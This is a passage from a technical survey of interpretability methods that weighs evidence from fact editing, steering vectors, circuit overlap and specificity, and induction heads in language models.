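When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the last token of the subject, and the edits generalised best in the middle layers. They took the match with the tracing results as confirmation that the middle-layer MLP blocks store facts. Several later editing methods relied on the same finding, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which applies them to the first MLP block of a two-layer model because that block had the higher tracing score.

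The search for $v_*$ can return any value that makes the model output "Paris", whether or not it resembles the way the model stored "Seattle". Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If they are right, a successful edit at layer 17 shows that the layer can store a fact, but not that it stored the original one.

### Does tracing predict where to edit?

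Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, restoring the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time. They then used ROME to edit each of the nine layers separately and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

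If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work better where tracing finds more of that fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. For many facts, tracing pointed outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor make their edits. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in editing success each factor could explain:

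| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These numbers make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from ROME's poorer results at the last layer.

The broader experiments avoid most of this problem. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The tracing effect was most strongly related to editing success when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings, which is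 the task most like tracing.

Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that it has a different purpose from editing. Tracing locates where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing requires finding where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. These places can differ because components add to a shared residual stream. Suppose layer 6 raises the logit of "Seattle" by 3 and nothing promotes "Paris". An edit that makes layer 12 raise "Paris" by 5 will change the answer, even though layer 6 still raises "Seattle" by 3. Similarly, an edit meant to erase the fact could suppress "Seattle" at layer 12 without changing what layer 6 stores.

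This is a good defence of tracing, but it weakens the argument that facts are stored where edits succeed. If an edit can override a fact from another layer, its success isn't evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Tracing did correctly identify the best *token* for ROME to edit, at least on average, though Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

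### Editing random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where the evidence from editing looked even better but was still misleading. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca, the model from the price experiment, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then edited each selected head's output by adding a vector pointing from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

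Intervening on the selected heads made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Repeating the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads was much less effective ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Many researchers would conclude from these results, without further tests, that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

But the probes and the vectors came from the same activations. A head with a poor probe would also tend to have a noisy vector, so the random heads might have done badly only because their edits were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, optimizing it to make true answers more probable and false ones less probable. With these edits, the 16 selected heads and many of the random sets did about as well as training all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were just as effective alone,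 and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

The trained edits were not entirely local. In layer $l$, each one added

$$\langle a^l, o^l\rangle \sum_h W_h^l\, b_h^l$$

to the residual stream, where $o^l$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, $W_h^l$ is head $h$'s output matrix, and $a^l$ and $b^l$ are learned. Wang and Veitch set $b_h^l$ to zero for every head outside the chosen set but put no such restriction on $a^l$. An edit to one head could therefore adjust its strength using information from the other 31. The result shows that writing through a single random head is enough to make the model truthful, but not that one head holds all the information the edit needs.

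This doesn't save the original claim, because edits to the 16 selected heads were equally unconstrained. It resembles the problem with unrestricted maps in causal abstraction, where the map itself can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The selected heads had a small advantage on a multiple-choice score, which is based on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on what the model writes. Wang and Veitch allow that these heads may matter for what the model "knows", but say that their results are not rigorous evidence for this either.

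They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. That seems right when the success is the only evidence. Comparing locations could still be informative. If the best available edit had worked at those 16 heads and failed almost everywhere else, the heads would have been special in some way, and the researcher could have asked why.

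### Building a steering vector

Editing changes weights permanently, while steering adds a vector to the activations each time the model runs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested a standard way to build such a vector. Each prompt has a question and two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the trait. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one answer might agree with the user's stated opinion and the other might not. The researcher runs the model with each answer in turn, saves the activation at the answer token, and averages the differences:

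$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right],$$

where $a$ is the activation, $x_i$ is the question, and $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the answers with and without the trait. The researcher also randomises which letter goes with the trait. Otherwise $v$ might just be the difference between "A" and "B".

She then adds $\lambda v$ during a run and measures the logit difference $m$ between the two answers. Plotting $m$ against $\lambda$ gives a dose-response curve. Tan and colleagues used seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and called its slope the steerability. A positive slope means that adding more of the vector shifts the model further towards the trait, and subtracting it shifts the model away.

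A smooth, rising curve looks like good evidence that the researcher has found the model's representation of the trait. For small doses, however, calculus predicts a straight line for almost any vector:

$$m(\lambda) \approx m(0) + \lambda\, g^\top v,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. A random vector also gives a straight line unless it is exactly at right angles to $g$, and if the line slopes down, reversing the vector makes it slope up. Tan and colleagues similarly point out that linear behaviour near the starting point is weak evidence that a model represents concepts as fixed directions. More informative questions are how much steeper the slope is than for comparable random vectors, whether the effect continues at larger doses, and whether it holds on each input.

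### Steering that works only on average

Tan and colleagues examined the last of these questions on 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits and opinions, with two chat models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families. The slopes varied widely between inputs. For several traits, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. An average can hide these reversals. If one input has a slope of 3 and another has a slope of −1, the average curve has a slope of 1 and rises steadily, even though steering moves the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on the second input.

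Some of the variation came from the answer format. Even though the training pairs were balanced, the vector worked better for some traits when the trait's answer was (A) and for others when it was (B), with similar differences between "Yes" and "No". Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for one letter wouldn't remove this bias, because that preference shifts the whole curve up or down, while the bias changes its slope. A vector that works mainly when the trait's answer is "Yes" may partly represent agreement instead of the trait in its label.

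Steerability depended mostly on the dataset, since the same traits tended to be steerable in both models (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues also built vectors from plain prompts and tested them with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The most steerable traits tended to remain so (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effects were weaker on average. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in the two settings, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, looks for the causes of these failures in the models' activation patterns.

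All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead asked steered models to write full responses. They tested vectors for hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects the concept in text. Their detection score is the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

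| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the model best. A prompt's success is not evidence that a particular direction in the model represents a concept, which suggests that a vector's success may not be enough evidence either. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 for detection without using the model's activations, so the high detection scores may largely reflect the words in the passages.

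The table also shows that detecting a concept and steering with it can require different directions. The linear probe and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well, but the difference between averages steered better, possibly because a probe's direction also has to cancel noise. Suppose an activation is $(s+n,\ n)$, where $s$ is the sentiment of a review and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best direction for reading sentiment is $(1,-1)$, because it removes the noise. But when sentiment changes, the activation moves along $(1,0)$, which is also the direction of the difference between averages. Adding the probe's direction would therefore also change the second number, which sentiment doesn't affect.

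Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the instruction. In earlier layers, steering too strongly also made the concept appear less. A feature can also score poorly because its label is wrong, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge for the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and relabel autoencoder features, and report that these came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters.

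### Could many vectors do the same job?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even a vector that steers well can't reveal which direction represents a trait, because infinitely many others would have the same effect. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in the activation on prompt $x$. If there is a vector $v_0$ with $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then

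$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)v,$$

so for small doses, $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically.

The algebra is correct for a single prompt, but the definition requires two vectors to have the same effect on *every* prompt. A $v_0$ that does nothing on one prompt may matter on another, and the proof doesn't show that there is a vector that has no effect on any prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements don't establish it either. They estimated that 86% to 94% of the activation space has no effect, but they based this on how activations vary across 200 prompts, not on how changing the activations affects later layers. If they used one activation per prompt, as elsewhere in the paper, the sample could vary in at most 199 of the thousands of dimensions for any model. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that have no effect on later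 layers.

They also steered two models on five traits, including sentiment, and found that adding a random direction at right angles to $v$ hardly changed how classifiers scored the text. These effect sizes compare one steered model with another, not with the unsteered model, so they would be just as small if $v$ itself had done very little. If $v$ did have a strong effect, the random direction's lack of effect would support $v$ by showing that not just any vector works.

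When a direction as long as $v$ was added on top of $v$, it moved Qwen's logits about as much as $v$ had. For sentiment, steering with $v$ moved them by 67.6, and adding the other direction moved them by a further 62.8. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that adding the direction was still less disruptive than replacing $v$ with a random vector, because it changed Qwen's logits only 0.67 to 0.73 times as much. But replacing $v$ removes one vector and adds another of the same length, roughly at right angles to it, so the activation moves $\sqrt2$ times as far. If every direction had the same effect, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The ratio was lower in Llama, from 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because $v$ affected the logits more than the other directions did.

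So the experiments don't show that very different vectors are interchangeable, but the paper's main warning, that successful steering doesn't establish what a vector means, is sound. A more ordinary reason for this is the choice of contrasting prompts. If the two sets of prompts differ in topic as well as sentiment, $v$ will mix topic and sentiment, like the direction fitted to comedies and horror films. Joshi and colleagues note that the same limit applies to sparse shift autoencoders. These learn from pairs of texts and, under certain assumptions, provably recover the concepts that vary between them, up to order and scale.

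### From moving a behaviour to representing a concept

If adding a vector $v$ at layer 12 makes a model write more favourable film reviews, this establishes that $v$ can change the behaviour at the strengths and on the prompts tested. The model might represent sentiment along $v$, but adding $v$ might instead directly raise the logits of words like "wonderful", or activate a pathway that the model does not normally use.

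A researcher can first check whether activations vary along $v$ without steering by measuring the projection $v^\top h$ (with $v$ scaled to length 1) on ordinary reviews. If the projection rises from −3 for the harshest reviews to 3 for the warmest, steering within that range resembles something the model does by itself. Steering that works only at a projection of 30 is much weaker evidence about the model's normal computation. An interchange intervention that swaps the projection between a harsh review and a warm one also stays between −3 and 3.

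Natural variation shows that the information is present but, as with Othello-GPT, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher can remove the component along $v$ and check whether the model gets worse at judging the sentiment of reviews. Steering alone doesn't test this. As with other ablations, a null result is ambiguous.

Specificity is especially important for sycophancy. A vector built from pairs in which the sycophantic answer always agrees with the user could just represent agreement. To tell sycophancy from agreement, the researcher can give the model the same false statement with and without a user who believes it. A sycophancy vector should make the model more likely to endorse the statement mainly when the user believes it, whereas an agreement vector would have a similar effect in both cases. She should also compare $v$ with a vector built the same way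 from shuffled labels, and measure the effect on unrelated abilities, though a decline there may only mean that those abilities share components with the trait.

Finally, the vector should transfer to tasks that use the same concept but require different outputs. If $v$ came from the model's own writing, adding it while the model *reads* a mixed review should raise the star rating it predicts the critic will give. A vector that only promoted cheerful words should not change that rating. For sycophancy, the researcher could take a vector derived from multiple-choice questions and test it on open-ended feedback, such as comments on a user's weak essay, where the answer is not "Yes" or "(A)".

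## Testing a circuit on other tasks

Researchers test circuits on other tasks to check either how general the mechanism is or how specific the circuit is to its task. If the same components appear in the circuit for a related task, the model may have a mechanism that applies beyond the original prompts. If ablating the circuit doesn't harm performance on unrelated tasks, the circuit is specific to its task. Overlap between circuits can therefore support a claim of generality and undermine a claim of specificity.

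### The same heads in a related task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object task with the Colored Objects task. A typical Colored Objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small does poorly on this task. They first confirmed that the indirect-object circuit reappears in the larger model with minor differences.

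They then traced the Colored Objects circuit by path patching. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, "content gatherer" heads bring information about the question to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) are in both. The circuits differ mainly in how they direct the mover heads. In the indirect-object circuit, three inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong name, while in the Colored Objects circuit, three content gatherers steer them towards the right colour.

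For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for two less similar tasks. The indirect-object circuit contained only 3 of the 18 components in a circuit for choosing a later year, and 4 of the 16 in one for naming capital cities. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the search for the indirect-object and Colored Objects circuits covered only attention heads. At least half of the components in each of the other two circuits are MLP blocks, which therefore could not match. If we count only heads, the overlaps are 3 of 9 and 4 of 7.

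The repair experiment is better evidence of a shared mechanism. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active on this task, but they don't help because they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

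The higher accuracy is not very informative by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to choose where the heads attended. Redirecting the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, as one might expect from lowering the scores of both wrong answers. The changes in the mover heads are more informative, because Merullo and colleagues had predicted them from the circuit for a different task, indirect-object identification. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the score of the right one. However, this does not show that GPT-2 Medium normally uses inhibition for Colored Objects. In ordinary runs, replacing the inhibition heads' outputs slightly improved the model's performance.

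A shared mechanism also doesn't require shared components, so counting shared components can miss it. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task in larger versions of GPT-2. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, five of the top indirect-object heads played the same roles on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly describes six instruction-following tasks that share an overall organisation but use partly different neurons. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, note that the field has no shared formal way to tell when two findings are evidence for the same mechanism. They propose comparing descriptions of what the components do and how they are arranged.

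### Running one circuit on another task

Another approach is to measure a circuit's faithfulness on a different task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, did this with a 58-million-parameter transformer trained to edit strings of symbols. They found a circuit for each of ten operations, including

- *copy*, which turns A B C D into A B C D;
- *swap*, which turns it into D B C A;
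- *echo*, which turns it into A B C D D;
- *repeat*, which turns it into A B C D A B C D;
- *reverse*, which turns it into D C B A.

Each circuit's score measures how closely its predictions match the full model's, with 1 meaning identical. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap because the two tasks have similar answers. Copying a string puts every symbol except the first and last where swap would put it. At the positions where the two outputs differ, the copy circuit scored 0.01, so its overall score on swap is not good evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

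Some circuits could also do another circuit's task. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the copy circuit could not repeat them. The copy circuit is the smallest of the ten, and the others contain most of it. Overlap was a poor predictor of which circuits could do each other's tasks. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end) had some of the highest overlaps but did worse on each other's tasks than other circuits did.

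Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do echo, but a network that keeps the components of both got 78% of echo prompts right. This is some evidence that circuits can work as building blocks. However, the full model can do echo too, so adding enough of its components to the repeat circuit must eventually produce the ability. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations instead would show how much the reverse circuit itself contributes. Combining circuits can also reduce accuracy. The reverse circuit alone reversed 96% of strings correctly, but its union with the swap circuit reversed only 45%.

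### Measuring specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether disabling a circuit harms performance on its own task more than on other tasks. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging parts of the ARC science exam.

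They found the circuits with attribution methods, which estimate each component's effect from gradients. For a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the basic score of a component $c$ is

$$\big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c},$$

where $a_c$ is the component's activation and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The score is misleading if $L$ is flat near the clean activation but falls further away, because the gradient is then close to zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and another method, RelP, which changes how the gradient is calculated by treating quantities such as attention weights as constants.

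On each prompt, they selected the top-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit consists of the components selected on at least half of its prompts. They then measured

- *reuse*, which is the size of this circuit divided by the number of components selected per prompt, so it is high when the same components matter from prompt to prompt;
- *necessity*, which they judged against a control that ablates a random set of the same size;
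- the *specificity gap*, which compares the circuit with those of the other tasks.

Let $\Delta_T(C)$ be the accuracy that task $T$ loses when they ablate circuit $C$. If $C_T$ is the circuit for $T$ and $C_S$ the circuit for another task $S$, the gap is

$$\text{gap}(T) = \Delta_T(C_T) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{S\neq T}\Delta_T(C_S).$$

Suppose a model's score on addition falls by 60 points when researchers ablate the addition circuit, and by an average of 58 points when they instead ablate each of the circuits for five other tasks. Then the other circuits matter to addition almost as much as its own. It makes sense to compare different circuits on the same task because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others.

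They ran the analysis with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, then again with single MLP neurons. These are the results for EAP-IG:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but not specific, and the reverse is true of the neuron circuits. Both kinds do well on necessity, so a researcher who tested only necessity would miss both problems.

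Unlike the specificity gap, the random control shows only whether the circuit matters more than an arbitrary set of components. A set of generally important components would pass this test for every task. A single random set can also mislead. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) repeated its control with ten random sets. In one test, ablating the selected heads of an OLMo model reduced accuracy by 80.5 points, while ablating random heads reduced it by an average of 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The selected heads therefore did about 1.4 times as much damage as random heads, whereas the original comparison, with just one random set, had suggested twice as much. The selected heads were concentrated in the first layer, where random ablations can also do a lot of harm.

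### Why the larger circuits overlap

The larger circuits have low specificity because they include most of the model's MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components includes an average of 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. In Qwen3-4B, it includes 30 to 35 of 36. Setting that many blocks to zero would damage almost any task, and blocks that score highly on every prompt also produce high reuse. These circuits are therefore too coarse to distinguish one task from another, but other circuits of heads and MLP blocks might still be specific. Making the circuits smaller helps only a little. With 5% of components, the gap was still near zero in most cases, and with 1%, the addition circuit became specific in most models.

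In Li and Subramani's experiments, changing the discovery method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP produced circuits of heads and MLP blocks with an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Two random sets that each contained a tenth of the components would overlap by about 0.05. MLP blocks make up 95% of EAP-IG's circuit for the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 19% of RelP's.

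RelP's circuits had a somewhat larger specificity gap, 5.4 points, but their necessity was only 0.11. The gap can't be large if ablating a circuit barely harms its own task, so researchers need to report the two numbers together.

When two methods disagree like this, comparing their circuits with a reference circuit may not show which method to trust. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than those from the basic score, although both overlapped heavily with reference circuits. A circuit can contain most of the right components and still lack one that the computation depends on. Similar choices of method also affect comparisons between stages of training. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines claims that two checkpoints of a model share a circuit, and includes controls matched for size and layer.

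### Smaller units and two exceptions

The neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two ARC tasks. But few neurons recurred across prompts, so a neuron circuit may be a better description of how the model handles some examples than of how it does the task.

The indirect-object task is an exception to the neurons' specificity, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely explanation when they repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across indirect-object prompts also had no effect on accuracy. But ablating each prompt's own top-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least about 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while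 the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit that keeps only recurring features therefore omits the ones the model uses to select the name.

Li and Subramani looked for task-specific parts of the larger circuits by separating the components shared by two tasks' circuits from those in only one, then ablating each group. On every task but addition, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the components unique to a task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Ablating the components unique to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So heads and MLP blocks can form a fairly task-specific group, at least for arithmetic.

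Sparse features behaved much like neurons and did not combine the specificity of neurons with the consistency of the larger components. In Gemma 2 2B, the average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. Feature circuits had the advantage of needing only about a tenth as many units to match the neuron circuits.

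Specificity also depends on which other tasks the researcher chooses. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important to it and measured accuracy on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in different domains.

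These neurons are specific to a domain but not to a single task. Their specificity would have looked low if Han and colleagues had compared only arithmetic tasks with each other, and high if they had compared arithmetic only with grammar. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also found circuits for arithmetic and language largely separate, even when the sentences were about as complex to parse as the arithmetic expressions. Anyone who claims that a circuit is specific should therefore name the tasks they compared.

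### Shared algorithm or general machinery

Tasks may share components because their algorithms have a step in common, or because the components do general work that every task needs, such as turning tokens into a useful format. Li and Subramani object that Merullo et al. and Mondorf et al. took overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out this general work. The objection is partly unfair to Merullo et al., who compared circuits for less similar tasks and correctly predicted the effects of the repair. But they did not ablate the shared heads and check whether the model could still do unrelated tasks.

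That experiment would separate the two interpretations, provided that some of the unrelated tasks have a different answer format. Otherwise the shared components may just process the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own comparison, where both tasks end in "yes" or "no". Each explanation predicts a different pattern of damage when the researcher ablates the shared components:

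| What the shared components do | Related task | Unrelated task, same answer format | Unrelated task, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step particular to the related tasks | Harmed | Spared | Spared |
| Processing the answer | Harmed | Harmed | Spared |
| General machinery | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed |

The mover heads in the indirect-object and Colored Objects circuits may belong in the second row. Both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, and four of the same heads also help produce the names of capital cities.

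Li and Subramani's evidence for the larger circuits mostly fits the third row. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mainly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Another attended to different tokens in different tasks, including digits in addition and names in the indirect-object task. This second head is hard to classify, because fetching the relevant words is general machinery but also a step in many algorithms.

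Varying both the fact and the task can narrow the possibilities further. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) ablated the components that a model uses to recall one fact in one task, and the damage was mostly confined to that fact in that task. If the model had a shared store of facts with a separate readout for each task, ablating components in the store should have harmed the fact on every task, and ablating components in the readout should have harmed every fact on that task. The components for the same fact in different tasks also barely overlapped, with an average overlap of 0.05 for neurons compared with 0.004 for random sets. These results count against a shared store and would help explain why editing a fact in one phrasing may leave it unchanged in another.

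Ablation shows which tasks need the shared components, but not whether those components carry the same variable in each task. Researchers can test that by predicting how the answer should change when they patch activations from one task into the other, as they did in Llama with ordinary sums and questions about months. Such a prediction would be hard to make if the two tasks merely depended on the same general-purpose components.

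### What low specificity does to a necessity claim

A circuit can be necessary for a task even if its specificity is low. If ablating a circuit destroys a model's ability to add, the circuit is necessary for addition under that ablation, even if the model also loses its ability to answer science questions. But that result doesn't support the claim that the circuit explains addition, or that someone could change how the model adds by intervening on the circuit without affecting much else. "Necessary for all six tasks" would describe the circuit more accurately than "the addition circuit".

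A component may still have a specific role within a circuit that is not specific as a whole. An MLP block might represent the sum along one direction of its output and contribute to other tasks through the others, so ablating the whole block would disrupt both. The researcher could look for that direction and ablate only it, or use resample ablation with closely matched prompts. Han and colleagues, for example, took each neuron's replacement activation from another version of the same problem, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. Doing the same with whole MLP blocks would test whether addition depends on the blocks' information about the particular sum rather than on their general contribution.

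## Induction heads and the claim to explain in-context learning

A mechanism that serves many tasks might explain an ability those tasks share. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a single type of attention head, the induction head, produces most of a language model's in-context learning, which is its ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. To test this, researchers need to know how the heads work and what in-context learning consists of. The second question is at Marr's computational level. The result depends partly on how researchers measure the ability.

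### Two heads that continue a pattern

When a text has the form A B … A, an induction head raises the score of B as the next token. To do this, it has to find B by the token that came before it. But as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the positions of B and the second A initially share no information, so the mechanism needs two attention layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about the first A to B's position.
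2. At the second A, the induction head looks for a position whose previous token was A, and attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B to the output.

In small models without MLP blocks, researchers can find both matching and copying in the weights. Let $W_{ij}$ be the amount by which the induction head's attention score rises when the current token is $i$ and the token before the attended one is $j$. A head that matches tokens should have large positive values where $i = j$. Olsson and colleagues therefore add up the diagonal,

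$$\mathrm{tr}(W) = \sum_i W_{ii},$$

which also equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. A high total shows that tokens tend to match themselves, though not that every token does. For copying, they examine the matrix that takes the attended token to the logits, whose eigenvalues are mostly positive in a copying head. Both measures correlate well with how the heads behave when the model runs.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a direct test of the steps. His team replaced each head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the first head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and also matching two preceding tokens recovered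 another 10%. The simple algorithm therefore describes the first head almost completely, but even with the longer matches it leaves out about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes.

Other models may continue patterns differently. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some heads in GPT-2 find the position of the earlier A and move one token forward, instead of looking for a position that records A as its previous token. The two methods reach the same answer by different steps, as the clock and the pizza do.

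### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour because weights are hard to interpret in models with MLP blocks. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the attended token's logit. Random tokens make it unlikely that the head is only predicting a plausible continuation.

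There is good evidence, even in some larger models, for the narrow claim that these heads continue repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on synthetic sequences, zeroing all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters fell sharply but stayed above chance. Ablating equal numbers of other heads had little effect. Mechanistic Validity calls induction heads "the gold standard in real models", but only for the claim of "two-head composition for in-context copying". Its *Verdict Tier 3* page gives the heads a lower grade, also for copying.

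The broad claim is that they account for most in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the term. One is few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several examples of a task and the model has to complete another. The other is the fall in a model's loss as it reads further into a text. They chose the second because it is more general, and measured it with

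$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, so a score of 0.4 means that this probability is typically about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times higher at token 500 than at token 50.

### Six arguments and their grades

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Four years before the schemes of 2026, they graded each of their six arguments by type of model and strength of claim. In each cell below, the first grade is for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, and the second is for the claim that they contribute most of it. A dash means they gave no grade.

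| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing during training | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| 2. A change of architecture | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| 3. Ablation | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | – / – |
| 4. Examples of abstract matching | – / – | – / – | Plausibility / plausibility |
| 5. The mechanism in the weights | Strong / weak | Strong / – | Medium / – |
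| 6. Similarity of small and large models | – / – | – / – | Analogy / analogy |
| Best evidence | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | Medium / medium |

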